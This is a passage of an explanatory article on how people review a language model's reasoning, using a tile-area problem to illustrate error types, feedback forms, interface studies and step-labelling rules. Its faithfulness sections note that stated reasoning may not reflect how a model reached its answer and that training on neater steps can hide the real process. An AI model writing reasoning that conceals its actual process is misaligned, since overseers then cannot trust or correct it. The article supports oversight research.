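# Human feedback on AI reasoning: finding flaws and gaps in a model's explanations and decisions, and using what is found

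## What reviewers look at and what counts as a flaw

Human feedback on AI reasoning means having people examine the reasons an AI model gives for its answers and decisions, point out where those reasons are wrong or incomplete, and use the objections to correct the answer or improve the model. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers found that such a model solves more problems when it is prompted to write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique they named chain-of-thought prompting. Developers now train "reasoning models" that do this unprompted. This produces a lot of text that looks like argument, which people can read and object to.

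Reviewers need to examine the reasoning as well as the answer to know how to repair a mistake. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, points out that the same wrong answer can come from a bad starting assumption, a bad inference or an earlier mistake that the model built on, and that each calls for a different repair.

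### A floor, four steps and one mistake

A bathroom floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. What is its area in square feet? The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that researchers use to test models, and Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used it to illustrate their study of how people check a model's work. Suppose a model solves it like this:

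1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. The area is 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches.
4. There are 12 inches in a foot, so the area is 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet.

Step 4 is wrong. A square foot is 12 inches on each side, so it contains 144 square inches, and 7,200 ÷ 144 = 50.

A step is one unit of reasoning that a reviewer can judge on its own, such as a calculation or an inference. Where one step ends and the next begins is partly a choice. If the model had put steps 3 and 4 into one sentence, a reviewer who marked that sentence wrong would have rejected a correct multiplication along with the faulty conversion.

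### What a reviewer may see

A reviewer sees at least the model's answer, such as "600 square feet". Usually there is also a stated explanation, the reasons the model gives the user with its answer. A reasoning model also writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the explanation and answer. Traces ramble, with restatements of the question, false starts and remarks to no one in particular. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives their length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Some products show a summary instead of the trace. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by running searches, editing files or calling other software, there is also a log of its actions.

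Outside reviewers seldom get the raw trace of the best-known commercial models. In 2026 OpenAI did not expose it through its developer API, and supplied a summary only to developers who asked for one. Google also returned only summaries for its Gemini models, and recommended that developers read them when a response goes wrong. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and on the newer Claude models the summary is empty unless the developer requests it. Asking the model for its reasoning is not a reliable alternative, because several of those newer models may refuse to reproduce it in the answer. These rules cover the interfaces for developers, and a company's own chat app can have a different display.

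Raw traces are available for some models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an API that returns the chain of thought and the answer in separate fields. OpenAI also gives developers the full trace of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. However, its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the trace to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions.

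These differences limit what a reviewer can find. With the full trace, a reviewer can look for the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified. With a summary, the reviewer can check only what it includes. If the tile solution came with the summary "worked out the area in inches, then converted to feet", a reviewer who knew the right answer could guess that the conversion had failed, but could not tell whether the model had divided by 12 instead of 144, or had divided by 144 and made an arithmetic mistake. With no trace at all, as Yu and colleagues note, a reviewer can still check the answer against outside evidence and inspect whatever actions the system recorded. An action log is good evidence of what an agent did, but it contains no reasons unless the model writes some along the way. Anthropic's API, for instance, can return short progress updates between actions,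 such as a note that the model has found the cause of a bug and is editing a particular file. A reviewer can then compare the note with the edit.

### Kinds of flaw

Researchers have made many lists of reasoning errors, mostly for mathematics, and the same half-dozen kinds recur under various names. A wrong calculation is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, such as 60 × 120 = 720. A false premise is a starting assumption that is untrue or contradicts the problem, such as that the tiles are eight inches wide. An invalid inference is a step that does not follow from what came before. "The floor is longer than it is wide, so it is twice as long as it is wide" is invalid, even though the conclusion is true of this particular floor.

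A contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true, such as the floor being 60 inches wide in step 1 and six feet wide in step 4. An irrelevant step contributes nothing to the conclusion, such as a calculation of the floor's perimeter, 360 inches, that no later step uses. A gap is a step, premise or check that the conclusion needs but the reasoning leaves out. *NeuReasoner* (2026) includes an example in its instructions for an automated checker, called a "dropped case", in which a solution assumes that x is positive without proving it. Going from x² = 9 straight to x = 3 makes this mistake, because x could also be −3.

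The categories overlap. In step 4 of the tile solution, the arithmetic is correct (7,200 ÷ 12 is 600) and the stated premise is true (a foot has 12 inches), so a reviewer could call the flaw an invalid inference. A reviewer could equally call it an unstated false premise, that a square foot contains 12 square inches. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) counts misinterpreted units as false premises, while the nine error types that Zhou and colleagues adopted include unit conversion as a separate type. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) groups use of the wrong formula with arithmetic mistakes. Counts of error types from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the labels match.

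Papers agree even less about irrelevant steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* tells reviewers not to mark a valid but longer route as an error, and *NeuReasoner* tells its checker to ignore inefficient steps. *MathDebugger* (2025) records redundant steps, but as a surface fault of expression. Such steps still do some harm to a reader with limited time, because they add more to read.

An error in one step can also carry into later ones. Yu and colleagues work through a trace that gives 29 as the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. The right remainder is 1, and the trace then uses 29 and three other wrong remainders in later multiplications. Those later steps may be valid reasoning from wrong inputs. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* has a separate label for errors that a step inherits, while *MathDebugger* has its annotators classify a solution by its earliest error. The tile solution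 has no inherited errors because its mistake is in the last step.

How strict the final verdict should be is a policy choice that needs to be made before reviewing starts. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives each step a 1 if it contains no error and a 0 if it contains any, then multiplies the scores, so one bad step makes the whole solution incorrect. The tile solution scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. This rule also fails some solutions whose answer is right. If the model had written 10 × 6 = 30 and 20 × 6 = 240, both steps would be wrong, but 30 × 240 is still 7,200, and a correct conversion would then give the right answer of 50 square feet. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies such cases and used human annotators to find them, because models were not good enough at spotting the bad steps. However, its annotators were allowed to overlook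 minor errors that did not affect the answer.

### Why gaps are harder to see

A reviewer can find an error in step 4 by reading and checking that step. To find a gap, the reviewer has to work out what a complete argument would contain and notice what is missing, though every sentence may be correct on its own. This can come close to solving the problem from scratch. Expertise probably both helps and hurts, since a person who knows the subject well can fill in a missing step without noticing that the model never wrote it.

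Even the corrected tile solution has a gap of sorts, because it doesn't state its assumption that the tiles touch. With quarter-inch grout lines between them, the floor would measure 62.25 by 124.75 inches, or about 54 square feet. A teacher wouldn't object to the omission, but someone ordering a heating mat to go under the floor might. Whether an omission is a flaw depends on what the conclusion is for, so a reviewer who doesn't know the purpose can't tell from the text.

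The gap in a decision is often a check that nobody made. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation on clinical cases in which models could request more information over several rounds. Some of the explanations were locally coherent, but the model had made its decision without asking for the decisive evidence. A reviewer who looked only for false statements could approve such an explanation.

Published schemes also disagree on how to classify gaps. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* puts missing steps under the wrong use of a rule. *MathDebugger* treats a missing step as a fault of expression but a failure to consider all the cases as a fault of logic. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) separates answers that fail to complete something the question required from those with a local gap in presentation. Each choice is defensible, but reviewers who had to guess which to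 use would label gaps inconsistently.

Summaries make the difficulty worse. If a summary of the tile solution contains no conversion step, the reviewer can't tell whether the model skipped the conversion or the summarizing model left it out.

### A wrong argument and an unfaithful one

A person may complain that a model's stated reasoning is wrong, or that it isn't why the model gave its answer. The second complaint is about faithfulness. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, whether or not it is a good argument.

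The tile problem shows that whether an explanation is correct is separate from whether it is faithful. GSM8K is public, so a model may have been trained on this question. It could recall the answer 50 and then write a correct four-step derivation that is unfaithful because it played no part in producing the answer. The faulty solution could be faithful if the model did get 600 by dividing by 12, as it wrote. That explanation would be a bad argument but very useful to a developer, because it identifies what needs fixing.

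A reader who has the full argument and knows enough about the subject can tell whether the argument is wrong. Reading is not enough to tell whether it is faithful, because the text is the same whether or not the model's answer depended on the stated reasoning. A mismatch, such as a trace that arrives at 50 followed by an answer of 600, is a reason for suspicion, but it does not identify the cause of the answer. As Yu and colleagues put it, finding the cause requires changing a premise or a step and observing what happens to the answer.

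Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They used reasoning traces that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 GSM8K problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later one with all randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions that asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a given sentence, and told them what it would change to. Mean accuracy was 29%, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that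 choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One of the test items suggests why. In a problem about a runner, a sentence giving the length of each sprint as 60 meters depended on a filler remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the earlier sentence that contains the figure. Deleting a filler remark may change what the model writes next without changing the calculation or the answer, so the experiment measures how sentences influence later ones and is weaker evidence of why the model reached its conclusion. The texts were also easy arithmetic from two models, and readers did better on DeepSeek-R1's (38%) than on Qwen3-32B's (21%). Still, people who had the text, plenty of time and a hint could barely tell which parts of it the model had used.

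So an objection to an argument is sound evidence about the argument but weak evidence about the process that produced it. Correcting step 4 on the page does not by itself correct whatever produced 600, and training a model to write better-looking steps can leave that process unchanged or even hide it.

### One objection in five forms

Once a reviewer has found the mistake in step 4, there are several ways to report it.

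| Form | The objection to the tile solution |
|---|---|
| Thumbs down | One click on a button under the answer |
| Step label | "Step 4 is wrong." |
| Written reason | "A square foot is 12 inches by 12 inches, or 144 square inches. Dividing by 12 converts lengths, and this is an area." |
| Corrected step | "7,200 ÷ 144 = 50 square feet." |
| Rubric criterion | "Converts the area correctly, by dividing by 144 or by changing both lengths to feet before multiplying: 2 points." |

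Giving a thumbs down takes a second and requires no mathematics, because anyone familiar with bathrooms can guess that this one does not cover 600 square feet. But the developer learns only that a user disliked something, which may have been the number or just as easily the tone, length or speed of the reply.

A step label, a reviewer's verdict on a single step, shows the developer where an error is. If the reviewer worked through the steps in order and stopped at the first error, the label also shows that they judged the earlier steps correct. But someone has to read and check those steps. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, undergraduates took roughly a minute per solution to judge it and name the faulty step, and those were school problems of four to seven steps. A trace of several thousand words would take longer. Step labels are also poorly suited to gaps, because the model never wrote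 the missing step.

A written reason, or critique, shows the developer what the model misunderstood, which can help predict other mistakes. For example, a model that confuses lengths with areas when measuring a floor will probably mishandle cubic feet as well. The reviewer has to understand the mistake well enough to explain it, and then spend time writing. The developer has extra work too, because free text varies in clarity and a person or a model has to interpret it before anything can learn from it.

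A corrected step shows what the model should have written, so it can be used directly as a training example. If the flaw is a gap, the reviewer can insert the missing step. To write a correction, the reviewer has to be able to do the work, not just find fault with it. The correction doesn't explain the error, so a developer who sees 12 changed to 144 has to infer why. Other corrections may also be good, such as changing the sides to 5 feet and 10 feet at the start in this case.

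A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually with points, against which someone grades an answer. Writing a criterion is the hardest of the five for the reviewer, who has to consider every acceptable way of solving the problem, not just the one in the answer under review. A careless criterion that required division by 144 would penalize the solution in feet. But the developer can apply a criterion to every later answer to the same question, and it catches omissions as readily as mistakes because it specifies what a good answer must contain.

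The form of the feedback also limits the training it can support. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer is right, so the tile solution gets a single "wrong" that counts against its three correct steps as much as against the faulty one. Process supervision trains a model on whether each step is right, so steps 1 to 3 would earn credit and step 4 would not. The solution with 30 and 240 inches gets full reward under outcome supervision because it reaches 50 square feet, but process supervision marks down its first two steps.

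## Laying out reasoning so that people can find the errors

Reviewers have to find a faulty step before they can label, explain or correct it, and how easily they find it depends partly on how the reasoning is laid out. The tile solution is four lines long, with the faulty conversion on its own line. The same mistake would be harder to spot in the middle of a long paragraph, and much harder in a trace of several thousand words where the model tries two other approaches first.

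Two recent experiments compared layouts on short problems and appear to disagree. Readers did worst with plain text in one experiment but located errors best with it in the other.

### Plain text against interactive displays

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and excluded four whose times suggested guessing or distraction, leaving 125. They randomly assigned each student to one of four displays of the same reasoning. The plain version used ordinary paragraphs. Another version split the text into separate steps, with buttons to move forward and back. A code version turned each step into a line of pseudo-code, such as "width = 10 × 6", and kept a running list of the values. A graph version drew each quantity as a box and joined the boxes with arrows, so that on the tile floor "10 tiles" and "6 inches" would both lead to "60 inches". The three interactive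 displays also kept the problem in a side panel, summarized its key numbers and gave each quantity its own color.

Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion, a contradiction or a missing step. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to enter the number of the faulty step.

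| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph beat plain text by 12 points for judging the solution and by 19 points for naming the step where the error lies (localization). Zhou and colleagues report that all three interactive displays beat plain text on both measures, but that the differences in accuracy among the three were not statistically significant. The benefit may come from features the displays shared, such as the side panel and the colors, rather than from drawing a graph.

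The accuracy figures need careful reading because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the figures are also very weak evidence about false alarms, which are reports of errors in correct reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they expected would tire people out.

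The paper also reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. H measures how far the groups' rankings differ, and three sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the three are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is the most doubtful, because the group averages differ by less than seven seconds while individual times vary far more, and no pair of displays differed significantly. One of the follow-up values for localization, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, can't be right, since U is always a whole number or ends in .5. The percentages don't depend on these tests, but someone should recompute the significance of the localization result from the raw data.

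Results for missing steps would be especially useful, because a gap leaves nothing on the page to check. Zhou and colleagues compared the displays on each kind of error, including missing steps, and found no significant differences, although the interactive displays tended to score higher on most kinds. For missing steps, this is weak evidence either way, because each student saw only one solution with a missing step. The figure for each display therefore rests on about 31 answers, and a 12-point gap between displays would mean a difference of four people. The displays may help less with missing steps than with other errors, because a display that gives each written step its own box or line has no box for a step the model left out. A graph might still help if the omission leaves a quantity with no arrow leading into it, because a reader could notice that without doing the mathematics.

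### Six ways of writing the same solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) varied the text instead of the display. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, solve each problem in six formats from earlier research on prompting. For the tile floor, the plain step-by-step format would look like the four-line solution. A "plan-and-solve" solution would begin with a plan (find both sides in inches, multiply, convert) and then carry it out. A "least-to-most" solution would break the question into smaller ones, such as "What is the width in inches?", and answer them in order. The other three formats were a direct answer, a solution chosen by majority vote among five attempts, and a solution that fills in a general template for problems of that type.

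Lim and colleagues recruited 50 participants in university classes. Each worked on one type of task: GSM8K problems, factual questions that require combining several passages, or puzzles about logic, dates and arithmetic. To test error-finding, they showed each person one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions had a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and the rest were correct. The participant picked the faulty step from a menu, which also offered "No error" and "I cannot determine".

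| Format | Wrong traces flagged | Right step, among those who named one | False alarms on correct traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
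| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Readers flagged more than 90% of the wrong traces in every format, but the formats differed in how often readers could say where the error was. The published localization rate for plain steps is 95.5%, because 21 of the 22 readers who pointed to a step picked the right one. Out of all 24 wrong traces in that format, the rate is 87.5%. The same calculation gives 73% for least-to-most and 50% for plan-and-solve.

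Plain text's lead over plan-and-solve is too large to be easily explained by chance. One possible reason is that a plan-and-solve solution can contain the same mistake in both the plan and the calculation, and a reader who picks the wrong one gets no credit. Even readers who found the right step often disagreed with the researchers about the type of error. With plain text, 10 of 21 gave the same label as the researchers, and with plan-and-solve, none of 12 did.

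The evidence on false alarms is much thinner. The reported rates, 7.7% for plain steps and 20.8% for least-to-most, reflect false alarms by two people and five people. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as a flag, so some of these false alarms may have been confusion rather than a claim that something was wrong. The mix of tasks also differs between formats, because only the least-to-most and template formats had planted errors in the factual questions.

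Participants partly recognized which formats helped them find errors. Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred formats that served them worse, which is true of plan-and-solve. It got the most votes, although readers located only half of its errors. But it got 13 votes, against 11 each for plain steps and least-to-most. When asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, participants put plain steps first with 16 votes, and least-to-most got nine.

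### Why the results can differ

The two experiments contradict each other less than their main findings suggest, because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues varied how the screen presented the same reasoning, while Lim and colleagues varied the reasoning itself and always presented it as a list of steps. Lim and colleagues' plain format let readers pick steps from a menu, so in that respect it was closer to Zhou and colleagues' separate-steps display than to the paragraphs that did badly. A developer could follow both results by having the model write a simple chain of steps and displaying the steps separately, with the problem kept in view.

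The tasks also differed in difficulty. Lim and colleagues' traces averaged fewer than four steps and contained only two kinds of error, while Zhou and colleagues' students faced nine kinds in solutions of four to seven steps. Repetition also helped Lim and colleagues' participants, who saw the same problem in six formats. They probably knew the right answer after the first two or three and could then look for whatever disagreed with it. Zhou and colleagues' students saw a new problem each time.

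The share of wrong items matters too. It was 90% in one experiment and 43% in Lim and colleagues' experiment. A reader who keeps finding errors has good reason to be suspicious of everything. That suspicion helps them find more errors, and it leads to few false alarms when only one item in ten is correct. Lim and colleagues' more even mix gave readers more of a chance to make both kinds of mistake, missing errors and flagging correct items.

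Neither experiment tested traces with hundreds of steps or errors that a model made on its own. The participants were mostly students checking short problems, not specialists checking work in their field, and they knew their task was to look for errors. Lim and colleagues planted no missing steps, although participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as an answer.

### Traces of a hundred steps

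*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system for reasoning traces that run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. The researchers first asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to diagnose an example. The users complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and several lost track of which premises supported which conclusions when the model went back and corrected itself. One user began with the plan, another with the key assumptions, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself.

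ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to sort them by function, such as planning, calculating or expressing uncertainty. It then picks out the sentences that make checkable claims and links each to the earlier sentences it relies on. In the tile solution, step 3 would link back to steps 1 and 2, and step 4 to step 3. The system searches the web for evidence on factual claims. For logical claims, it translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic and runs a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption makes this test fail, so the system should flag some gaps as well as false statements.

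The reader sees the result at three levels. A timeline of all the steps marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps it affects. Below it, an outline groups the steps into sections with short summaries. The full text appears alongside and scrolls to whichever step the reader selects. Clicking a suspected error shows the evidence or premises behind the flag.

Most of the detector's red marks are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that human annotators had labeled. On average it caught 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught fewer errors (66%), but 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to miss as few errors as possible because a reader can check a false flag quickly, whereas a missed error may force a search through the whole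 trace. On the longest trace, however, with 154 checkable sentences, about 19 of every 20 flags were false. Many false flags arose because the system wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it.

Sixteen people then tried the system in sessions of about 50 minutes, using two traces. One trace was a 97-step arithmetic problem. A mathematics student started at the final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had written that it must borrow from the thousands digit but then failed to reduce that digit. The other trace answered a question about the 1977 New York Yankees baseball team. A doctoral student noticed that the model first gave some statistics as an uncertain memory and later treated them as established, without new evidence. He also noticed that the model had collected facts about one player, Roy White, and then dropped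 him without making the comparison that the question required. The screen showed this as a branch of steps that never reached the answer. A reader of the raw text would have had to remember White many paragraphs later to notice that he never came up again.

These cases suggest how a layout might help with long traces, but the study doesn't establish that it does. Participants rated the system 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but Chen and colleagues didn't report how many errors people found, and no comparison group read the same traces as plain text. High ratings are poor evidence that people find errors, since Lim and colleagues' participants gave the most votes to a format in which they located only half of them. When one step affected many others, the lines in the display also crossed so densely that one participant complained it was impossible to tell which steps they connected.

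### What the links between steps mean

The graph display and ReasonDiag both show links between steps. A language model draws these links by reading the text and working out which statements support which. The links describe the argument but don't show whether the reasoning is faithful, though a reader could mistake them for a record of how the model reached its answer.

Readers can't supply the missing information themselves. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people did barely better than chance at identifying which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer were no more accurate. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Familiarity with reasoning traces made no difference either.

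A good layout can help someone check whether step 4 follows from step 3, but not whether the model used step 3 when it wrote step 4.

### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

In ordinary use, nobody tells people to look for errors, and a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people rely more on incorrect outputs. They also cite *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong*, a 2024 paper by Si and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion.

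Lim and colleagues found similar evidence in their questionnaire, which asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The average was 1.84 for direct answers and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the five formats with more reasoning, so people were less inclined to check when they had more to read. Participants located errors best in the plain steps format, and also said they would rely on it most. These are stated intentions, and the planted errors were in another part of the study, so relying on these traces was not a mistake. Still, adding an explanation to encourage users to check the answer may result in fewer of them doing so.

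The main reply is that this depends on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported the opposite effect in a 2023 paper, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, and Lim and colleagues take from it that users verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. Fok and Weld argue in a 2024 article that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The two sides are compatible, because an explanation exposes a wrong answer if it is easy to check but otherwise mostly makes the answer look well supported.

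The sessions with ReasonDiag fit this account. Participants diagnosed false factual claims immediately when the system put search evidence next to them. Subtle logical errors took longer because participants had to reconstruct the argument, even after the system had shown them where to look. Someone who knows how many square inches are in a square foot can check the tile conversion in a few seconds, but would need to run a search to check a half-remembered baseball statistic unless the display already included the search results.

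### When errors are rare

A reviewer in a working system will usually encounter far fewer errors than the participants in these experiments did, which changes how far a report of an error can be trusted. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, of which 50 (5%) are wrong and 950 are correct, and reviewers perform as Lim and colleagues' participants did.

With plain steps, reviewers flagged 22 of 24 wrong traces and 2 of 26 correct ones. At those rates, they would flag about 46 of the 50 wrong traces and about 73 of the 950 correct ones. With least-to-most, they flagged 24 of 26 wrong traces and 5 of 24 correct ones. At those rates, they would again flag about 46 of the 50 wrong traces, but also about 198 of the 950 correct ones.

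The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of traces that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong traces that reviewers flag, and *f* the share of correct traces that they flag, then the fraction of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For plain steps this comes to 39%, and for least-to-most to 19%. In the experiment itself, where about half of the traces in these two formats were wrong, the figures were 92% and 83%. The readers are equally skilled in both calculations. The difference comes from the 950 correct traces, any of which readers could wrongly flag.

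The false-alarm rates are too uncertain to plan a budget around. Two false alarms in 26 traces are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 25%, which would mean between 9 and 238 false reports. Reviewers who find an error in only one trace in twenty may also become less suspicious, and so raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors, but neither experiment tested this.

In this example, a developer who treated every report as correct would penalize more good reasoning than bad. A second reader can reduce the problem. If someone with the same error rates rechecks each flagged trace and the developer keeps only the traces both readers reject, about 42 true reports and 6 false ones remain for plain steps, and about 43 true and 41 false for least-to-most. This assumes that the two readers make their mistakes independently. In practice, a confusing but correct step will probably mislead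 both.

### Choosing a layout

A designer must first choose a format for the model's reasoning. Plain steps have the best results so far for helping people locate errors. Plan-and-solve is slightly more popular, and a stated plan may help people who want to judge the general approach before reading the details, as one of Chen and colleagues' users did. Changing the format can also change the answers. Lim and colleagues found that only 27 of 140 candidate problems had the right answer in all six formats, so a developer should check a format's accuracy before adopting it for readability.

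A simple interface for short solutions shows separate, color-coded steps beside the problem. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between this and more elaborate displays. A graph had the highest scores and shows how steps depend on each other, which may be worth the effort for reasoning that branches, but it becomes hard to read as the links multiply.

A summary of a long reasoning trace is quick to read but can hide the faulty step, while few people will read the full text. An overview that links to the original text is a reasonable compromise, provided that readers can always reach the steps it leaves out. Showing one step at a time makes each step easier to examine, but readers need to see steps 2 and 60 together to notice that they contradict each other.

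If the system marks suspected errors automatically, its designer also has to balance missed errors against false alarms. A low threshold for flagging suits work where a missed error has serious consequences and reviewers have time to investigate. Busy reviewers who see many false flags may learn to ignore the true ones. Showing the evidence behind each flag makes it easier to check.

An answer form that asks reviewers to name the faulty step shows the developer where to look and discourages vague suspicion, but it gives reviewers no way to report a gap. An option such as "something is missing between steps 3 and 4" would fix that. An "I can't tell" option keeps confusion from being recorded as an error, as long as the developer counts those answers separately.

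A designer can choose a layout by asking users which one they like or by measuring which errors they find with each. Asking is easier, and preferences matter because people may not use a display they dislike. Measuring requires traces with known errors and enough correct traces to count false alarms. Preferably, these come from the model and the kind of work that reviewers will face.

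## Marking reasoning step by step: instructions, experts and agreement

Even when a display separates the steps clearly, someone has to read each one and record a verdict on it. A project collecting these verdicts splits the text into steps, chooses the labels, writes instructions, chooses reviewers, has more than one person mark the same work, and settles their disagreements. The rules differ so much between projects that careful reviewers on two different projects can give the same solution different labels without either making a mistake.

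### Splitting the text and choosing what to mark

The simplest way to get separate steps is to have the model separate them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 step labels on a model's solutions to high-school mathematics problems. OpenAI first trained the model to start each step on a new line. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time to solve recent olympiad problems and mark where each step began and ended. They discarded responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps, where an "incorrect" label would hardly narrow down the location of the error.

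Most reasoning traces are continuous text, so a person or a program has to divide them into steps. A sensible place to divide them is wherever a reviewer might accept what comes before and reject what comes after.

A project also has to decide which solutions reviewers should mark. In the first phase of PRM800K, labelers saw several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, because the alternatives were often repetitive and labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they marked whole solutions the model had written in advance. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current scoring model rated highly, since the scoring model must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 13% of the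 second-phase solutions reached the right answer, although 74% of the labeled steps were correct. Choosing solutions this way avoids paying people to label obvious mistakes, but the resulting labels can't be used to estimate how often the model goes wrong.

### The labels, and what happens after an error

PRM800K labels each step positive, negative or neutral, but the paper defines "neutral" in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress, while a positive step also moves the solution forward. Suppose a model begins the tile problem by writing "Each tile is six inches wide." That step is positive under the main text's definition, because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral under the appendix's. Lightman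 and colleagues kept the third label so they could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. Postponing that hard decision is reasonable, but it only works if every labeler uses "neutral" to mean the same thing.

Projects differ most in how they treat the steps that follow an error. In PRM800K's second phase, labelers stopped at the first negative step. Hard2Verify labels every step, and counts a step as incorrect if it relies on an earlier incorrect one, even when its own logic and arithmetic are fine. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) went further and labeled every step after the first error "incorrect". It used no human reviewers. A model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, a formal language with a program that checks whether each step follows. The "incorrect" labels in the ordinary-language version began at the first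 step that failed this check. School examiners, by contrast, often give credit for sound work that uses a wrong number from an earlier step, a practice known as "error carried forward".

Suppose that a model makes its mistake at the start of the tile problem:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 50 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. The area is 50 × 120 = 6,000 square inches.
4. There are 144 square inches in a square foot, so the area is 6,000 ÷ 144, or about 42 square feet.

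| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (PRM800K, second phase) | Incorrect | No label | No label | No label |
| Reject steps that rely on an error (Hard2Verify) | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Reject every later step (LeanPRM) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Error carried forward | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | Correct |

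The share of correct steps ranges from zero to three quarters, depending on the rule. Published totals also depend on the rule. Pandit and colleagues report that 780 of their 1,860 steps were incorrect, but that figure includes steps that only inherited a mistake, so the models made fewer than 780 separate mistakes.

Stopping at the first error takes the least work. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer to check against, a reviewer has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong, so marking it adds little effort. But any independent mistakes after it go unrecorded. Hard2Verify's rule takes more work because the reviewer has to determine which later steps depend on the faulty one. A project with enough time could label inherited errors separately, as *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* does, and then derive any of the other versions from those labels.

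### True steps that lack a reason

Reviewers also need a rule for steps that are true but that the model has not justified. Take the question "What is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every odd n greater than 1?" and this solution:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. This product is always divisible by 3.
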